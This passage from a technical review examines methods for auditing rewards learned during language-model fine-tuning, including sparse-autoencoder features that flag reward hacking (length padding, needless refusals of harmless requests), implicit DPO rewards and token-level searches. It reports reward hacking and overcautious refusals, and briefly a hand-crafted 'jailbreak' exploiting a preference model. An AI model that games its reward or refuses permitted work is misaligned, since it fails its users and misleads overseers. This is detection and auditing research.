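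It is not entirely clear which rule produced the published features. The appendix describes a permutation test, which checks whether random sets of responses would show an equally large $H_i$, and defines the final set as the features that pass it and have a positive average contribution. This definition omits the threshold of 2. With 100 hacked examples, a feature raised by 0.4 standard deviations would be about four standard errors above its usual level, so it would easily pass the test but fall far short of the threshold.

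### What the flagged features found

Beigi and colleagues test the method on three kinds of reward hacking. One is synthetic, with a separate "gold" reward that measures true quality. The other two are a bias towards long answers and the refusal of harmless requests.

They flag 22 features for the length bias. Judging by GPT-4o's labels, these concern verbose elaboration (eight), redundant restatement (six), unnecessary caveats (five) and list-like padding (three). The 19 they flag for excessive refusal concern stock refusals (seven), deference and hedging (seven), and phrases that invoke safety (five).

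They then use the flagged features' total contribution to detect hacked responses. The results below are AUROCs, each the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Kind of reward hacking | Score from the training reward | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length bias | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
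| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper's abstract also claims more than 90% precision. The area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision over all thresholds, was between 0.78 and 0.84, so the 90% figure can only apply at a strict threshold.

The flagged features had an advantage over both baselines because they were chosen using labelled hacked examples. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference such a baseline can make. They trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, and selected features that separated the two groups very cleanly. A classifier that only counted words and phrases reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out text. Three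 cues alone (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer) reached 0.70. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their features mostly measured whether the solution was complete, not how good the reasoning was.

Beigi and colleagues also try four repairs, each of which trains the fine-tuned model further. The first rewards only the unflagged part of the score, and the second also subtracts the flagged part. The third caps the flagged part. The fourth fine-tunes the model on its own best responses, ranked by the second repair's score. The second repair worked best against excessive refusal, reducing refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, compared with 14.5% for the best existing method they tested. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

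So the flagged features track needless refusals well enough to train against. The SAE may not have been necessary, though, since a penalty from a classifier trained on the same hacked examples might also have worked.

The method's main restriction is that it needs 100 to 500 labelled hacked examples. These examples already define the fault, although Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds the features "without being told what to look for". They acknowledge in their limitations section that this requirement makes unanticipated faults hard to find. In the goblin case, OpenAI could have collected such examples only after someone had noticed the goblins.

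An auditor without hacked examples could instead read the features in order of weight. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this can expose a flaw in a reward model. It uses the features that mattered to an open preference model's score to write, by hand, a "jailbreak" response that got a high reward. The same could be done with a reconstructed reward, but a high score might then reflect an error in the reconstruction rather than anything the fine-tuned model learned.

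### Learned feedback patterns inside the fine-tuned model

The work above analyzes a copy of the reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues instead looked for traces of the training reward inside the fine-tuned model. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Training Objectives*, coined the term "implicit reward model" for the changes inside a language model during RLHF that lead it to produce high-reward text. The later version replaces this term with "learned feedback patterns".

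The old term is easy to confuse with the implicit reward, which depends only on the two models' probabilities. Learned feedback patterns are changes in activations, so two fine-tuned models with identical log-ratios may have different ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also uses the old term for a reward that any language model defines through its probabilities.

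Marks and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, to write positive film reviews. The training reward was the sum of the words' ratings in VADER, a list of words that people have scored from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The team then trained SAEs on the five layers whose weights had changed most.

To read a reward from the activations, they used sets of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They scored "great" as the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and "awful" as the negative of its distance from "okay". They then trained a linear probe, a simple regression model, to predict these scores from the SAE's output, and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

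| Model | Kendall's tau with VADER | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

All three correlations are close to zero, and only Pythia-160M's is statistically distinguishable from zero. The probe for GPT-Neo gave "precious" a value of −0.81, while the word's VADER rating is 2.7. Marks and colleagues suggest that the models failed to learn fine differences between words, since the probe for Pythia-160M was more accurate for words that the model used often.

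The columns are hard to reconcile, though. If half the words were positive, this level of sign accuracy would produce a tau of 0.30 to 0.37 even if the probe ordered words of the same sign at random. The correlations and the signs may come from different sets of words. Until that is clear, the low values of tau are weak evidence of a gap between what the models learned and what the developers rewarded.

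In two further tasks, the team used DPO to make models, including the larger Gemma-2B, either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. The probes only had to tell positive from negative examples, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. But a model can represent the difference between toxic and polite text before any fine-tuning, so a probe on the base model might have done equally well. *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*, an earlier account of the project, describes training SAEs on both the base and the fine-tuned model, which would allow that comparison.

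Marks and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which features were relevant to the film-review task, then switched those features off. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160M and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70M, and did not change for GPT-Neo. These effects are small, and to interpret them we would need to know how the reward changes when the same number of other features are switched off.

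### Checking what a feature means

Language models write the feature labels in these projects. Beigi and colleagues take the 100 passages from the hacked examples that most activate a flagged feature, and ask GPT-4o what the passages have in common. Using only hacked examples biases the labels towards faults. For example, if a feature responds to all lists, GPT-4o receives only lists from bad responses and may reasonably label the feature "list-like padding".

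*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis to test on new positive examples and on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positives but should not activate the feature. For the label "unnecessary caveats", a hard negative could be a medical answer with a warning that the patient needs. If the feature also activates on that answer, its label should be "caveats", and a repair that penalises the feature may remove useful warnings.

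A label can also be too vague to fail such a test. Zhang and colleagues report a feature for "calculations and programming" with a positive weight, which GPT-4o describes as covering scientific calculations, programming concepts and even narratives with a technical theme. Two of their three printed examples end in a boxed answer, the same cue that helped separate high-reward from low-reward solutions in the study by Nagilla and colleagues. "States a final answer" might therefore be a better label, although it doesn't fit the third example, which is about reusable code.

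Researchers often use language models both to write labels and to grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that neither step can be checked against a correct answer. Their system collects labels from three language models, scores each label in three ways and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, while a person decides the cases that matter most. Agreement is imperfect evidence because the models may share the same biases. The system also distinguishes bad labels from bad features, such as a feature that responds to unrelated texts or two features that split one concept arbitrarily. If such splitting occurs in IR³, the method of Beigi and colleagues, its 22 length features may represent far fewer than 22 separate habits.

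Even a correct label only describes when a feature is active, which may be a poor guide to how it affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in four language models and measured how the probability of an answer changed. Predictions based on how the features' activations varied with the output got the direction of this change right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature, got it right in 91% to 97%.

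This warning applies to *SAFER* (2025), which selects a reward model's features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. It applies less to the weights in IR³, because only a linear layer separates the features from the score. Removing a feature from the rebuilt vector therefore changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution.

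That arithmetic doesn't show what in the text activated the feature, and earlier layers may matter in ways that can't be seen from the last one. For each layer of two reward models, Nadaf compared the layer's direct contribution to the score with the effect of swapping its activations between a preferred and a rejected response. On one pair of responses about helpfulness, the last layers contributed most, but swapping the first layers had the largest effects. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. Three pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a layer can contribute a lot to the score directly and still have little effect when its activations are swapped.

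Some biases may not correspond to a single feature. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced a reward model's biases about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer by removing one or a few directions from its activations, but this worked less well for sycophancy and for a preference for the style of particular language models. *HARVE* (2026) found that removing a whole set of directions linked to reward hacking worked better than removing parts of the set separately. Beigi and colleagues tested their method on length and refusals, which may be among the easier cases.

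The most direct test of a label is to edit the text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two responses and a proposed explanation of why a reward model prefers one of them. A language model adds the behaviour named in the explanation to the worse response and removes it from the better one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it. GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of these tests passed 38% to 48% of the time.

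For a recovered reward, an auditor who has both models' weights can extend this test by computing each response's log-ratio before and after the edit. Suppose adding caveats raises the reconstructed score but, averaged over many responses, leaves the log-ratio unchanged. Then the label describes the scoring network correctly, but the preference for caveats is a reconstruction error rather than a result of fine-tuning.

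## Scoring tests: how well the implicit reward judges new text

A scoring test is broader than editing a response and recomputing its log-ratio, which checks one explanation at a time. Researchers take pairs of responses that people, or a strong language model, have already compared, and count how often the preferred one has the higher implicit reward, against the 50% expected from guessing.

The implicit reward is usually compared with an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. DPO allows a close comparison because it fits log-ratios to preference pairs with the same loss that reward models use, so the results below mostly concern models trained with DPO. PPO and supervised fine-tuning don't directly train log-ratios to rank pairs, so log-ratios from those models might do worse.

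### A small but consistent disadvantage

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using one of three preference datasets for each run. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

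A new dataset changes both the prompts and the style of the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To vary the responses, they kept the prompts from one dataset but had Llama 3 models write new responses and GPT-4 compare them. The explicit model did better in both cases.

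The gap also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

On the *RMGAP* benchmark (2026), the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tülu 3 model also scores lower than three explicit reward models of similar size, averaging 55.4 compared with 61.9 to 70.0. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward type.

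### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin et al. looked for the cause by comparing two kinds of reward model that start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. The two differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the language model's activations at the end of the response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

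To see why this matters, suppose that only the final layer can change during training. One small step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ then changes the explicit reward of any other response $y$ in proportion to

$$h_y\cdot(h_{y^+}-h_{y^-})$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at the end of a response. The reward rises if the new response's activations are more like those of the preferred response. Activations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains too, even if it shares no words with it.

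The implicit reward behaves differently. Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words. Training teaches it to prefer "yes" to "no" by raising the "yes" logit by 1.5 and lowering the "no" logit by 1.5, and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

| Answer | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | 77% | +0.66 |
| sure | 40% | 17% | −0.84 |
| never | 10% | 4% | −0.84 |
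| no | 10% | 1% | −2.34 |

"Sure" means the same as "yes" here, but its probability falls because that of "yes" rises. The probability of "never" falls by the same proportion, so the implicit reward gives "sure" and "never" the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for all one-word responses if the activations are frozen. On pairs of words not in the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50% however long training lasts.

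In longer responses, the effect can be worse than a tie, since training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one. This can happen because the formula for one training step then has a coefficient for every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match, but it can be negative if they differ and each was likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

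### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree. They trained four small models on these, this time updating all the weights. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, which means it almost always scored disagreement above agreement. This is an extreme case, with eight responses and 50 passes through the data.

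A more realistic test used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased or translated the test set's responses.

| Test set | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
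| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Programming (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward is ahead in all four chat rows, but the rewriting did not cause the gap. The explicit reward lost 6.5 points under paraphrasing and the implicit reward lost 6.7, while translation reduced the implicit reward's score by less. Razin and colleagues argue that even the original test set partly tests wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That would explain why the gap existed before any rewriting.

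A second experiment, with training on mathematics, produced a much larger gap. Both rewards were about 97% accurate on new pairs from the training dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward was 98.8% accurate and the implicit reward 51.5%. Razin and colleagues classify this shift as a change of wording, but the RewardBench pairs come from a different dataset and may differ in other ways too.

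After training on chat, the implicit reward beat the explicit reward on some new subjects, by 22 points on one set of mathematics pairs and by 8 points on programming. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so differences of two or three points mean little, but these gaps are much larger. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for them to future work.

The 10-point gap on the original chat data also contrasts with the near tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. Differences in training may explain this. Razin and colleagues made five passes through a small dataset, until both rewards fitted over 99% of it, while Lin and colleagues made one or two passes. A model that has nearly memorised its training pairs may depend more on their exact wording.

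### Generating is not the obstacle

The implicit reward may also be less accurate because it is harder to learn. Raising the reward of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write that answer, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues tested the implicit reward on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. Yet the same model never produced a valid route when asked to write one for each network.

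This is possible because log-ratios measure relative change, so a valid route can become a thousand times more probable while the model still almost never writes it.

The explicit reward kept its advantage on reworded text when the activations were averaged over the whole response and when the base model was left out of the implicit reward, so neither of these differences explains the gap. A third kind of reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. It handled paraphrases about as well as the explicit reward. The implicit reward's weakness therefore comes from using the probabilities of the response's own words, rather than from using a language model's probabilities in general.

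In the route experiment, samples from the two models would never have included a valid route, so a method that relies only on such samples, such as contrastive IRL, could not have shown directly that training favoured valid routes. An auditor who can compute log-ratios can test any text, including text that neither model would ever write.

### A poor judge can be an accurate record

None of this makes the log-ratio a less accurate record of how the model changed. If "sure" became less probable, its log-ratio should be negative, even if people like "sure" as much as "yes". When the implicit reward gives a worse response a higher score, the mistake may also reveal something the model learned by accident during training.

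Log-ratios are hard to summarise, even when an auditor reads them correctly. In the experiment on agreement, an auditor who tested only the training wordings would conclude that the model had learned to agree, while one who tested only the paraphrases would conclude the opposite. Neither set of texts shows how often the model now agrees.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of responses that mean the same thing before taking the ratio. In the four-word example, the total probability of agreeing rises from 80% to 95%, so the summary "it agrees more" is right even though the probability of "sure" fell by more than half. For longer responses, there are too many wordings to list, but an auditor could sample many responses from each model and count how often each position appears.

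A reconstructed reward might hide such differences by itself. The scoring models in the earlier controlled tests apply a linear layer to activations, as explicit reward models do, so they should give paraphrases similar scores. This would make their preferences easier to describe, but they might score "sure" highly even when fine-tuning had lowered its probability.

### Length

The best-documented bias of implicit rewards is towards long responses. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which people slightly favoured longer responses. In the dialogue dataset, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained models' responses were about twice as long.

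The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own responses. An auditor who checked only the preference data would have missed this. Penalising length during training shortened the responses, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 penalised settings.

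The bias towards length matters when developers use implicit rewards to choose training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter. Explicit reward models can favour long responses too. Fein and colleagues test for this by making correct answers to school mathematics questions more verbose. The same test would work equally well with log-ratios.

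However, a correlation with length does not prove that training rewarded length. Token log-ratios are positive on average in the fine-tuned model's own responses, so their total tends to rise with length. Suppose fine-tuning had taught a model only to use British spelling. Its longer responses would usually contain more British spellings and therefore have a higher total log-ratio, even though fine-tuning had not favored long responses.

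The same caution applies to *LaSeR* (2025), which compares a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with its base model. In 32 attempts at one competition problem, the total log-ratio rose with the number of tokens, and longer attempts tended to end with higher totals. Because wrong solutions are often longer than correct ones, the paper concludes that the implicit reward is an unreliable guide to solution quality. That conclusion is reasonable, but the totals would rise in almost any comparison of two models.

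Park and colleagues have better evidence of a learned preference, because their models wrote longer responses. An auditor could also check whether fine-tuning made the token that ends a response less probable at points where the base model would have stopped. If it did, the model has learned to continue.

Some developers remove the bias by averaging the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model trained this way. The average may measure quality better, but it no longer measures how much a response's probability changed. If a 100-token response has a total log-ratio of 10 and a 400-token response has a total of 20, the shorter one has the higher average (0.1 versus 0.05), although the longer one's probability grew by a far larger factor.

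### Applying the difference to another model

Transfer tests ask whether the change from fine-tuning still works when researchers apply it to a different model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, took the log-ratios of a small fine-tuned model and its base model and added them to the log-probabilities of a larger base model:

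$$\log\pi(\text{token})=\log\pi_{\text{large base}}+\big(\log\pi_{\text{small fine-tuned}}-\log\pi_{\text{small base}}\big)+\text{a constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities at each position add up to 1. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which place is right. The large base model has learned the right place but tends to give other facts, such as his year of birth. The combination gives the right place.

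Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models, with GPT-4 as the judge. They scored each combination on a scale from the small fine-tuned model's performance to the large one's. Adding the small models' difference to a large base model achieved nearly 70% of the possible improvement in factual accuracy, but less of the improvement in helpfulness. Much of the factual gain presumably came from what the large base model already knew. The helpfulness result is better evidence about the difference itself, and it suggests that the difference lacks part of what fine-tuning teaches a large model.

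They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their log-ratios. Changing the proportions moved behaviour smoothly from one model's to the other's, with no further training. This supports treating log-ratios as rewards that can be added together.

The method has one theoretical weakness. A token's log-ratio includes the value of what the small base model is likely to write next. If the large model would continue differently, the same token may need a different adjustment.

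*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the difference to generate training data. A 3-billion-parameter model generates responses, favouring tokens that its DPO training made more probable. To keep the text sensible, it may choose only among tokens that are plausible under the DPO-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains a larger model on these responses. The figures below are average scores on two instruction-following benchmarks.

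| Larger model's training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary responses from the small DPO-trained model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Responses guided by the log-ratio | 48.0 | 36.7 |

The last two rows use the same small model, so the improvement comes from the method of selecting words. Selecting words by the log-ratio exaggerates what the small model learned from DPO, and this exaggeration helped the larger model. Results were best when the method balanced the log-ratio against the DPO-trained model's ordinary probabilities, and better when the two models were closer in size.

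These results show that at least part of a recovered difference carries over to other models. If the log-ratios reflected only quirks of one small model, adding them to another would have been useless or harmful. But each transfer was between models in the same family, which probably share much of their training data, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

Transfer can also succeed without anyone understanding what is being transferred. If the small model's training had accidentally rewarded mentions of goblins, the larger model might start mentioning goblins too. An auditor who believes that fine-tuning taught a model to use caveats can test this by adding the log-ratios to a related model that seldom uses caveats, then counting the caveats in its responses.

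## Released models: reading the implicit reward across a whole vocabulary

Every test so far depends on which responses the researchers chose or sampled, so a change that appears in none of them goes unnoticed. With one-word answers, an analyst can avoid this by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary, since any reply must begin with one of them.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, exhaustive token search, to study explicit reward models. The researchers applied it to ten leading open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma or Llama. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including emoji, blank space, and fragments of words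 and code. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score and read the top and bottom of each list.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked the vocabulary quite differently. The one built on Gemma put variants of "love" at the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The bottom of the Gemma list was mostly violent words and slurs, while the bottom of the Llama list was mostly code, with ".assertFalse" last. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data. An auditor who tested only plausible answers would probably have missed these low scores.

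Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the rankings. Code scored badly on both questions, and noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. A high score on one question can therefore mean either that the answer suits the question or that the reward model scores that answer highly whatever the question. Comparing scores on opposite questions helps to distinguish these two cases.

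### Why the raw log-ratio fails

In 2026, Christian and colleagues applied the same search to the difference between two language models, because any such pair defines an implicit reward. This takes much less computation than searching with a reward model, since a language model scores its whole vocabulary in one step, while a reward model has to process each answer separately.

Ranking tokens by log-ratio, the obvious score, fills the list with irrelevant tokens in practice. Most of the vocabulary is tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and some of them will have very large log-ratios. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, compared with 0.69 for one that rises from 20% to 40%.

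The remedy that Christian and colleagues chose is the mixture-weighted log-ratio. If $p$ is a token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second, the score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

This gives 0.0000035 for the rare token and 0.21 for the common one. The table applies the eight measures the paper considers to these two tokens and to a third, whose probability rises from 0.01% to 10%, as an answer's might if fine-tuning had strongly promoted it.

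| Measure | One in a billion to one in a million | 20% to 40% | 0.01% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 6.9 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Log-ratio, log-probabilities below −20 raised to −20 | 6.2 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Log-ratio, log-probabilities below −10 raised to −10 | 0 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Log-ratio × $p$ | 0.000000007 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| Log-ratio × $q$ | 0.0000069 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Mixture-weighted log-ratio | 0.0000035 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
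| Log-ratio × geometric mean of $p$ and $q$ | 0.0000002 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon log-ratio | 0.0000003 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The last measure is the difference between the two terms that sum to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. All the weighted measures remove the junk, but they weight the third token differently. Weighting by $p$ gives it almost no weight because it was rare to begin with.

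The drawback of the weighting is that the result is no longer a reward in the strict sense. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the rewards rose in two equal steps of 1, and so did the log-ratios. The mixture-weighted scores are −0.34, 0.08 and 0.27, which rise in unequal steps of 0.42 and 0.19. Training the base model on these scores would not reproduce the fine-tuned model for any β. The weighting can also reverse the order of two answers, as it does for the first two tokens in the table.

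The new score measures how visibly an answer's probability changed. Auditors often want to know this, but the score hides rare answers that matter. If people asked a question a billion times, an answer with a probability of one in a million would still appear about a thousand times. *Diff Mining* filters out noise another way, by looking for tokens that keep gaining across many positions of unrelated text.

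### Recovering ten authority words

To compare the measures, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give answers associated with authority. They chose ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy", "duty" and "tradition", and paired each with 36 versions of the question about the greatest or best thing. They trained the model for 50 passes over these 360 examples and tested it on nine further versions of the question. The fine-tuned model answered each with one of the ten words.

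A perfect measure would rank those ten words in the top ten. Four measures did so when the test prompts used the same chat formatting as the training examples: the log-ratio with a floor of −10, the log-ratio weighted by $q$, the mixture-weighted log-ratio and the Jensen–Shannon log-ratio. With different formatting, the $q$-weighted and mixture-weighted versions tied for best.

Christian and colleagues write in the main text that the mixture-weighted version outperformed all the others, but they report this tie in the appendix. They preferred the mixture-weighted version for its symmetry. Swapping the two models only reverses its list and flips the signs, whereas the $q$-weighted ranking depends on which model comes first. Symmetry is convenient for comparing two unrelated models, but it matters less when one model came from the other, since the order is obvious.

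The test was also easy. After so much training on so few answers, the ten words were probably the model's ten most likely answers, so an analyst could have found them without the base model. The result shows that these measures preserve an obvious change. A harder test would raise the probability of ten words from 2% to 3% each, while the model still gave its old answers most of the time.

### From Gemma to Llama

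Christian and colleagues then asked which implicit reward would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, using the instruction-tuned version of each. These are the four largest scores in each direction for the greatest thing ever:

| More probable in Llama | Score | More probable in Gemma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.504 | ** | −0.506 |
| That | 0.295 | Love | −0.386 |
| Un | 0.143 | Hope | −0.048 |
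| Cur | 0.075 | Life | −0.039 |

The largest difference on Gemma's side is in formatting, since the two asterisks start bold text. Among whole words that could answer the question, "Freedom" and "Love" are far ahead of the rest. The paper relates them to agency and communion, two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe human values. Agency concerns individual goals, such as freedom and success, and communion concerns relationships, such as love and friendship.

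The list fits that description less well further down. On Llama's side, "Friend" is sixth and "Har", probably the start of "Harmony", is seventh, and both point towards communion.

Fragments like "Har" may also stand out because the two models split words into tokens differently. The search covers only the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, about two thirds of Llama's and one third of Gemma's. If both models answered "Harmony" equally often, but Gemma wrote it as one token and Llama as two, "Har" would look like a preference of Llama's. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models with different tokens requires care. The problem does not normally arise between a fine-tuned model and its own base model, because fine-tuning rarely changes the vocabulary.

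The contrast between the two words also appears in other pairs of models. Christian and colleagues compared each instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with each Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, 21 pairs in total. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairs. The pairs are not independent, since they combine three Gemma models with seven Llama models, and all the scores come from one question.

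The paper also reports that the gap between the two words grows with model size, but the difference may not become more visible in the models' answers. Against the same Llama 3.2 3B, the score for "Freedom" was 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model, 0.83 with the middle one and 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability for the word is the same each time, so the larger Gemma models must give it less. If Llama answered "Freedom" 30% of the time and Gemma's probability fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the score would rise from 0.86 to 1.55, although users would hardly ever see Gemma give that answer in either case. The weighting removes tokens that are rare in both models, but a token that is common in one can still get a large score because its probability in the other is tiny.

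A broader test used 82 agency and communion nouns and 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The base versions of the two models, which had only been pretrained, showed the same differences, so these did not originate in either company's instruction tuning.

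The main limitation for studying fine-tuning is that Google and Meta trained these models separately, so the implicit reward between them describes how their answers differ rather than the effect of any fine-tuning.

### Reward models inherit the difference

The comparison of language models was meant to explain a pattern in reward models. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues had found that reward models with the same base model tended to produce similar rankings. However, a reward model's place on a public leaderboard predicted these similarities much better, and the base model added little to the prediction once they accounted for leaderboard place.

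To study agency and communion in the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues tested ten released reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 263 words and the same 54 prompts. The reward models differed in the same direction as the language models, by about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama reward model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama reward models therefore favour agency only in comparison with Gemma's, since communion words still outnumber agency words at the top of their lists.

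Similar comparisons for five moral categories were less clear. Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma reward models did, both as answers to the question about the best thing and as answers to the one about the worst thing. Gemma reward models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both questions. A model that valued authority should rank those words lower as answers to the negative question, so these results look more like a general tendency to rank certain words highly than a moral value.

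Released reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The Gemma reward model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama reward model's scores changed in the opposite directions.

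More data reduced the gap further. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models largely disappeared at about 100,000 pairs. That was not enough for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's did. Two released reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which Christian and colleagues think may also have preserved its biases.

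These results also matter for reconstructed rewards, because several of the scoring models in the earlier controlled tests use a language model's activations. If such a scorer inherits a preference for "love" from Gemma, an auditor could mistake it for something the fine-tuned model learned. Refitting the reward on another model's activations, which can also expose an overconfident posterior, would help her catch the mistake.

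### Models before and after fine-tuning

Of these comparisons, only the authority test computes log-ratios between a model and its own fine-tuned version. The experiments with newly trained reward models also follow a model through training, but they track scores instead of probabilities.

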